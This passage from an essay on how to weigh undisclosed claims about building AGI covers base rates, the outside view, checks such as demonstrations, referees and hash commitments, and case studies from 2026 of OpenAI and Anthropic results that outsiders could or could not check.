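But people remember Hinton and his colleagues because they were right. A fair comparison would include everyone who stuck with an unpopular approach to AI, such as the people who spent decades typing common-sense facts into CYC. Say 2 of 40 unpopular approaches transformed the field, which is 5%. If 1 in 10 such successes would take someone most of the way to AGI, the claimant's chance is 0.5%. These numbers are invented too, but the success rate for the whole class will always be much lower than for its famous members. Hinton and his colleagues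 also published their methods, and they were right that neural networks would work, which is much less than knowing how to build AGI.

Whether you start with the cranks or the scientists matters less than it seems to, as long as you count each fact about her once. If you start with the cranks at 0.01%, you haven't yet used her scientific record, so you multiply by its ratio of 20 and get 0.2%. If you start with the accomplished scientists at 0.14%, you have already used her record to put her in that class. Multiplying by 20 as well would count it twice and give 2.8%, which is far too high. The answers of 0.2% and 0.14% are close partly by luck, since the numbers are invented, but two calculations that use the same facts about the same person should roughly agree.

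The remaining problem is a shortage of cases. Most members of a broad class are not much like the claimant, but narrowing the class to people very like her might leave only three, too few for the rate to mean much.

### The outside view and its critics

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a school course on decision-making. Each member estimated that the team would need between one and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's expert on school courses how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The expert had known how similar teams had done when he made his own estimate, but he had not used that knowledge.

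Kahneman and Dan Lovallo used the story in 1993 to explain the difference between the inside view and the outside view. The team had taken the inside view by thinking about its own plans and progress. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose contests first identified superforecasters, likewise recommends starting from how often similar things happen and then adjusting for the details of the case. The worked example followed roughly this method, using likelihood ratios for the adjustments.

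Yudkowsky thinks people rely too much on base rates. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he argues that whether you should expect to do something unusually well depends on what other people would have gained by doing it first. You shouldn't expect to find an underpriced share, because thousands of professionals would get rich by finding it before you. But there may be no reward for noticing that a medical treatment could be better. When ordinary light boxes did not cure his partner's winter depression, he hung up more than a hundred bright bulbs at home, and he could find no study that had tried so much light.

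This test is consistent with Christiano's point that a private insight into AGI became less plausible as the field grew crowded. Yudkowsky also warns that the method is easy to abuse, because people looking for broken institutions will think they see them everywhere, even where institutions work.

*Hero Licensing* (2017), an imaginary conversation that Yudkowsky wrote as a supplement to the book, is about his own ambitions. It is set in 2010, when he was writing a long Harry Potter story that later became popular. A sceptical character judges his chances by how other writers of such stories have done. Yudkowsky complains that people like this sceptic are really asking whether he has the status to attempt something great, as if he needed a licence to be a hero.

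Yudkowsky is right that people sometimes disguise a judgement about status as one about probability. But the success of his story is weak evidence against base rates. He chose the example himself, and he wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when he already knew the story had done well. He also had a large readership from his blog before he began the story. A sceptic who ignored that readership would be making the mistake of stopping at the base rate, and Tetlock doesn't recommend stopping there.

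Yudkowsky had made a more careful version of the case in his 2008 debate with Hanson. "The Weak Inside View", a chapter of their book, argues that the outside view works well when the new case comes from the same process as the old ones, as with one school course after another. When the causes differ, Yudkowsky thought it better to reason about them, but to draw only rough conclusions, not exact dates or numbers. This seems reasonable, and it may apply to AGI itself, which nobody has built before. It is less convincing for *claims* about AGI, because the usual causes of error in the people who make them, such as hope, pride and a lack of criticism, are the same as in other fields.

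Yudkowsky also gives untested plans very low odds. In 2022 he wrote that if a clever scheme in a field like AI alignment seemed certain to work even to him, its real chance might be about 50%, and that a scheme that seemed 40% likely to work had no chance. He was writing about plans to save the world, in a partly joking post, but an untested design for AGI would deserve a similar discount.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had written a long summary of Tetlock's work, once strongly supported the outside view. But in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he recommended that people stop using the term because they had begun to use it for many different things: counting similar cases, extending a trend, trusting a survey of experts, correcting for a bias by guesswork, or just feeling that something sounded like science fiction. Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines was on both his list of things people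 call outside views and his list of things they call inside views. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and thought the other uses benefited from the good reputation of reference classes.

Kokotajlo had also heard someone say that we have to rely on the outside view to understand AGI takeoff because nobody has ever seen one. He thought this was backwards, since taking the outside view means counting past cases.

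Several readers of *Taboo "Outside View"* thought it went too far. One reviewer replied that people also misuse the words "truth" and "capitalism", and nobody wants to give those up. The reviewer suggested asking people which meaning they have in mind. Another reader kept the terms "inside view" and "outside view" because they mark a real difference between looking for mechanisms and looking for patterns, but agreed that the name "outside view" makes some arguments sound stronger than they are. One example was Hanson's comparison of AI to the arrival of agriculture and then industry, which rests on two earlier cases.

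Kokotajlo's complaint also applies to the sceptic in the 2022 discussion, who appealed to "base rates" without naming a reference class. That makes the argument closer to a prior based on experience in the field, and perhaps partly on how strange the claims sound. The conclusion still seems about right, because the reference classes for which counts exist mostly support it. Those counts are better support for the argument than a general appeal to "base rates".

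### What about the real pioneers?

Critics of this reasoning often object that anyone relying on base rates would have dismissed every real pioneer. That is true, at least until the pioneer produced some evidence. Whether it is a good objection depends on how many mistaken claimants that person would also have dismissed.

You can compare the possible policies with the measure of surprise used earlier for forecasters, on which lower is better. Take the 2,000 claimants again, 2 of whom are right, and suppose an outsider gives all of them the same probability:

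| Probability given to every claimant | Surprise from the 2 true claims | Surprise from the 1,998 false claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 bits | 1,998 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 10% | 6.6 bits | 303.7 bits | 310 bits |
| 0.1% | 19.9 bits | 2.9 bits | 23 bits |
| 0.001% | 33.2 bits | 0.03 bits | 33 bits |
| 0% | infinite | 0 bits | infinite |

The outsider who says 0.1% is badly wrong about both pioneers but still does far better overall than someone who is generous to everyone. At exactly 0%, though, a true claim would be infinitely surprising, and no evidence could change the outsider's mind, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The sceptic's "~0 chance" therefore needs to mean a small probability above zero.

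The Wright brothers are a good test case because for several years they had a working airplane and many people didn't believe them. By the end of 1905 they had made a flight of more than half an hour near Dayton, Ohio. They then stopped flying until 1908 and would not show the machine to buyers who hadn't signed a contract. In 1906 the Paris edition of the *New York Herald* asked whether they were "fliers or liars". Many people had falsely claimed to fly, so a Parisian who knew only that two bicycle makers said they had flown was right to doubt it.

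But more evidence was available to anyone who looked for it. *Scientific American* was also sceptical in January 1906. It then wrote to the reported witnesses and accepted the story within a few months. Most of the remaining doubters were convinced when Wilbur Wright flew in public near Le Mans in August 1908. A false claimant has almost no chance of flying in circles over a racecourse, so the likelihood ratio was large enough to outweigh even a very low prior. The doubters in Paris were wrong for about two and a half years. Their low prior was reasonable, but they should have written to the witnesses in Ohio.

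The early believers in deep learning also convinced people with results. In the 2012 image-recognition contest, AlexNet's five best guesses all missed the right answer for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Many researchers switched to neural networks over the next few years. A Canadian research institute had been supporting Hinton's group with a fairly small programme since 2004. It could justify this without thinking that Hinton was probably right, as long as it thought that he had a reasonable chance and that the work was cheap compared with what it might lead to.

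A low probability is a reason not to believe a claimant yet, but not always a reason to refuse to check. If a proper check costs $20,000 and one claimant in a thousand is right, the expected cost of finding a true one is $20 million. That is a lot for a charity but very little for a government that thinks the secret could end the world. For claimants whose public work has already raised their chance of being right to 2%, the expected cost falls to $1 million.

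The pioneer can reasonably believe something quite different from outsiders because she has evidence they haven't seen. If she has tested her idea and it worked, she may be right to give it a 60% chance while everyone else gives it 0.1%. She should base her estimate on her test results, which distinguish her from the 1,998 false claimants, and not on how sure she feels. Nearly all of them probably feel sure too, so her confidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1, even for her.

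## How can a claim be checked when its details are kept secret?

A pioneer may have good evidence that she can't show outsiders. The sceptic in the 2022 LessWrong discussion named three ways for her to earn some of their confidence without publishing the idea. She could demonstrate what it does, have someone trustworthy assess it in private, or publish other work as impressive as she says the secret is.

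### Demonstrations, referees and public work

A demonstration is usually the most convincing check, because it tests what people want to know. If a researcher says she has a much better way to train AI, a tester can give her system unpublished problems and count how many it solves. A good score proves that the system can solve such problems, but not that she knows why. The inventors of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, for example, had a real result but a largely wrong explanation for it.

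She can also rig a demonstration if she controls the conditions. The Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine of the 1770s, beat most opponents because a strong player was hiding inside. A modern inventor could fail fifty times in private and show people only the attempt that worked. The system that does well in the test may also differ from the one released to the public. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* (2025) notes that the final version of OpenAI's o3 model did worse on ARC Prize's puzzles than the preview version had.

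Even an honest demonstration reveals that a result is possible, and so does a rumour of one. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematics questions that each carry a $1 million prize. In OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the rumours and a jump in its internal model's performance led it to try all the open problems. About 88 hours after launch, its AI agents had an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The rumours contained no method, but they helped OpenAI decide what to work on.

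A private referee can examine the method as well as the result. But the referee then learns the secret, so they must be discreet as well as able to understand it. Many of the people able to judge an idea about AGI work for companies that would like to build it. In the 2019 discussion of Taylor's essay, one participant doubted that any generally trusted judges exist. Another replied that you only need someone whom both you and the secret's holder trust.

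The holder of a secret idea may choose a friend as referee, or keep asking referees until one approves. If each referee independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a bad idea, the chance that at least one of seven will approve it is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. A referee may also depend on the holder's money. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a supposedly independent mathematics test, and that this came out only after OpenAI announced a record score on it. Even an honest referee can report at most that an AGI idea looks promising, because nobody can be sure it works without building the system.

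Publishing comparable work reveals the least about a researcher's secret, provided the work isn't too close to it, but is also the weakest evidence that she has one. It shows that she is capable, and many capable people have no secret. She could also exaggerate her share of a team's success.

### Sealed predictions, bets and partial disclosure

Someone with a secret can prove that she had it by a certain date. In 1676 the English scientist Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv". Two years later he revealed that they could be rearranged into a Latin sentence meaning "as the extension, so the force", his law of springs. The letters were of no use to rivals, but they let Hooke show that he had known the law in 1676.

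People now commit to a secret prediction with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the text gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string. A researcher writes down her prediction, adds a long random password so that nobody can test guesses, and posts the hash of the two together. When she later publishes the text and the password, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that she hasn't changed a word.

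The hash reveals almost nothing about the text before she publishes it. It proves that she had the text, but not that she had good reasons for it. She can also cheat by posting hashes of many predictions. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, so she could post a hash of each set under different names and reveal only the set that turned out to be all correct. To prevent this, she should post her hashes in one public place and promise to reveal all the texts on a fixed date.

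A bet adds a penalty for being wrong, but its terms also reveal information. A researcher who bets heavily that some neglected kind of network will overtake the transformer tells rivals what to study. If the stake is small, she may value the publicity more than the money.

Bets about the end of the world have the further difficulty that the winner can't collect. In 2017 Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan got round this by having Caplan pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. If Yudkowsky could otherwise have borrowed at 3% above inflation, $100 would have cost him about $147 after 13 years. He breaks even when

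200 × (1 − p) = 147

which gives a probability of doom, p, of about 27%. The bet therefore suggests that he thought doom at least that likely. But he also joked that he wanted to take advantage of Caplan's habit of winning bets, and even a completely serious bet would show only that he believed his forecast.

The 2019 proposal to say how much of a forecast rests on undisclosed reasons is useful because it lets readers work out how much their own estimates depend on trusting the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance by 2035, but would give it 15% on the public arguments alone. His undisclosed reasons have multiplied the odds by about 3.8. A reader who starts at 5% should move to about 17% if he trusts those reasons completely, and stay at 5% if he doesn't trust them at all.

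The split doesn't show whether the hidden reasons are good, and the forecaster could make it up. But it reveals very little about those reasons. One participant in the 2019 discussion worried that if you say timelines are short because two technologies fit together neatly, someone will combine them, and a percentage alone doesn't name the technologies.

### What nuclear physicists kept secret

That participant drew a comparison with nuclear weapons, where some secrecy made sense. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if an atom absorbed one neutron and released two, the reaction could spread through a lump of material and give off an enormous amount of energy. He patented the idea, and in 1936 he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

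Szilard was right about the danger, but he didn't know which element would work. He spent years on the wrong ones and had nearly given up by December 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium atoms were splitting. So for five years Szilard had a real and dangerous secret but couldn't have built a bomb. Someone who met him in 1935 should have handled his idea carefully without thinking he was close to a weapon.

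In early 1939 Szilard asked other physicists not to publish how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. The next year American physicists agreed to hold back sensitive papers. They withheld, for instance, Enrico Fermi's finding that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, judged it unsuitable, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them.

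In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that British and American physicists had stopped publishing papers on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. He could infer this from their silence because they had published eagerly until then. You can learn much less from the silence of an organisation such as MIRI, which had ordinary reasons for keeping most of its research private.

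The nuclear case is also easier for outsiders to judge than secret claims about AGI. Laboratories in several countries repeated the fission experiment within weeks, so by 1940 physicists knew that fission was real and only the details were secret. Outsiders have to take it on trust that someone with a private theory of intelligence has discovered anything.

### Caution, funding and planning

The commenter who compared Yudkowsky's position to tenure wanted to fund secretive researchers, whom he called "sorcerers", without deferring to them. He listed points on which others might disagree with him, including whether Yudkowsky's public writing was enough to earn such a position.

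Different decisions need different amounts of confidence. If acting on a claim costs C, and acting is worth B when the claim is true and nothing when it is false, then acting makes sense when

probability that the claim is true > C / B

Suppose a true claim is worth $100 million to whoever acts on it, and take some invented costs:

| Decision | Cost | Smallest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
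| Handle the idea carefully, for instance by not posting it online | $2,000 | 0.002% |
| Fund its holder for a year | $500,000 | 0.5% |
| Redirect a $50 million research programme to fit the claim | $50 million | 50% |

In the earlier worked example, the claimant's chance of being right was 0.1% before anyone looked at her work, about 2% after people saw her impressive public work, and about 80% after a successful independent demonstration. She would deserve careful handling from the start and a grant after the public work, but nobody should plan around her claim before the demonstration succeeded.

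The formula fails if B can grow without limit. If the secret might save the world, almost any probability seems to justify almost any cost, and a stranger could get your money by describing a bigger disaster. Planning around a false claim can also do harm that the formula leaves out. For example, fear of a German bomb helped to start the American project, but the Germans turned out to be not close to having one.

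### One model and two scores

People inside AI companies can know more than outsiders without having a private theory, because they can use systems that nobody else has seen. In 2026 the companies made several large claims about such systems, and outsiders were able to check some of them.

The cleanest check was a demonstration on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) describes tests of Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. The testers used two harnesses, meaning the software that connects a model to the game and manages what it remembers. In the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, Astra could keep only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning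 between requests and condensed long histories, using features OpenAI had designed for its own models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The difference between the columns is larger than most of the differences within them. Astra did better with no extra reasoning in OpenAI's preferred set-up than at full effort in the Standard one.

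Both of the best scores are accurate, but they measure different things. The 62.7% is for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and the 99.9% shows what it can do with its own tools. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the higher figure. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people then compared it with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so it should have been compared with the 62.7%. The Next Web admitted that it had made the same mistake.

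OpenAI had some grounds for preferring its own set-up. It had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the official harness understated what Sol could do. The gain from 7.8% to 62.7% is very large in any case. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" but did not claim that it was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks.

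Outsiders learned a lot from the test about what Astra can do, but almost nothing about how OpenAI trained it. The test is strong evidence that the company has a very capable system, but it does little to show that anyone there knows what is still needed to build AGI.

### Proofs from a model nobody else can use

Mathematics seems well suited to checking a secret system, because a company can publish a proof in full while keeping the model that found it secret. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 372 problems or families of results. The company withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it.

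Some of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have one, and that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain mistakes. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the papers to be correct or fixable but thought some would have errors, possibly serious. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he worried most about the papers no computer had checked, which were more than half.

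Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. It had disclosed less in August, when it released ten results and Willison noted that nobody knew how many attempts had failed. But readers would still need a list of the failures to see which kinds of problem the model can't solve.

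Readers can't use the proofs to confirm OpenAI's account of how the model found them. The company told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but it did not publish the prompts or name the model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results. Whether OpenAI's account is accurate matters for AGI because a machine that works alone is much more impressive than one that needs experts to steer it.

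Journalists also disagreed about whether OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the breakthroughs. Engadget wrote that it had, while IBTimes Australia wrote that the group had not endorsed them. OpenAI had consulted the group about how to release the papers. A company can evidently benefit from a referee's reputation even when the referee hasn't endorsed its claims.

A computer can confirm that Lean code proves a theorem, but people have to confirm that it is the right theorem. In a study described in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thought the code probably did solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

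### The Yang–Mills committee

The same weakness became more serious on 26 October, when OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. Mathematicians want to know whether the theory can be defined rigorously without approximations. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private and gave it to a committee of five physicists. On 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee said it was satisfied. It published about a million lines of Lean code but withheld the written proof, which its members did not claim to understand fully.

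This was close to the private assessment that the sceptic had suggested in 2022, and it had some success. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that the theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on.

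Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, called OpenAI's claim to have settled the existence part of the prize problem "extremely misleading". He pointed out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem statement excludes this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes certain properties of the theory. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he added that a month of secrecy had let the company's claims spread while nobody outside could challenge them.

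On 25 November the committee released everything it had, marking the remaining material as unassessed. Douglas and colleagues still thought a short check before release was valuable, but accepted that the group doing the checking shouldn't set the policy. Both sides have a point, since the referees caught a weakness before the proof came out and critics raised further objections once they could read it. A few days of private checking would probably have been enough for a proof that can't hurt anybody.

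### Claims that only the company can check

Outsiders have even less evidence to check when a company measures its own work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, its AI model, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each part of it.

Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress, which is consistent with the 26% figure for Claude. If the staff did as much as before and Claude's 26% was all extra, total output would be 1 / 0.74 of its old level, a rise of about 35%. The rise would be smaller if Claude had taken over work that people used to do. An outsider can't check either finding, though a company that wants to impress people has little reason to make up the finding of no sustained doubling.

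Ilya Sutskever helped create AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In a late-2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how training would have to change for machines to learn the way people do. Sutskever said he had a lot of opinions about it, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He expected machines that learn like humans in five to twenty years.

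He didn't cite danger as a reason for keeping the details secret, and the obvious explanation is that he has competitors. In the same interview he said that people don't know how to build these systems, so he was claiming to have promising ideas rather than a finished method. His public work makes that believable. Investors have put billions of dollars into his company because of his record, without seeing a product, but their funding doesn't give anyone else a reason to plan around his dates.

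### How long an insider's lead lasts

OpenAI published the ten mathematical results in August, about a month before it began releasing Astra, and Willison identified the model behind them as an internal version of Astra. So its staff were using a version of the model at least a month before the first customers were. The Yang–Mills proof stayed private for longer. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, another of Woit's posts, quotes OpenAI as saying that its models produced the proof on 9 September, eleven weeks before the committee released all the material. Woit also describes a week-long meeting on AI and particle physics just before the announcement, where some participants knew what was coming but couldn't talk about it.

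Outsiders were sometimes close behind. The night before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that he and Levent Alpöge had solved a related problem that many saw as a step towards it. Scientific American reports that he accused OpenAI of learning of their progress and adopting their approach, which OpenAI denied. Alpöge works for Anthropic, so he was an outsider only to OpenAI. Woit found that within hours of the committee publishing the Yang–Mills code, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of it.

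These cases are about results, which spread quickly once someone publishes them. A training method can stay private for longer, and OpenAI gave no date for releasing the mathematics model. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* describes that model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", so the company's employees knew of a big advance that the public couldn't test. That should make them better at predicting the next few months. It helps less with a forecast for 2040, because they learn about each new model only two or three months early.

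Safety staff probably don't learn more about how to build AGI from this access than their colleagues do, though they may learn different things. Someone whose job is to try to make an unreleased model deceive people or break into computers will often know more about its dangerous abilities than the engineer who chose its training data. The engineer will know more about where those abilities came from, which is closer to what anyone building AGI would need. Safety researchers at universities and nonprofits usually have neither advantage, unless a company invites them to test a model before release.
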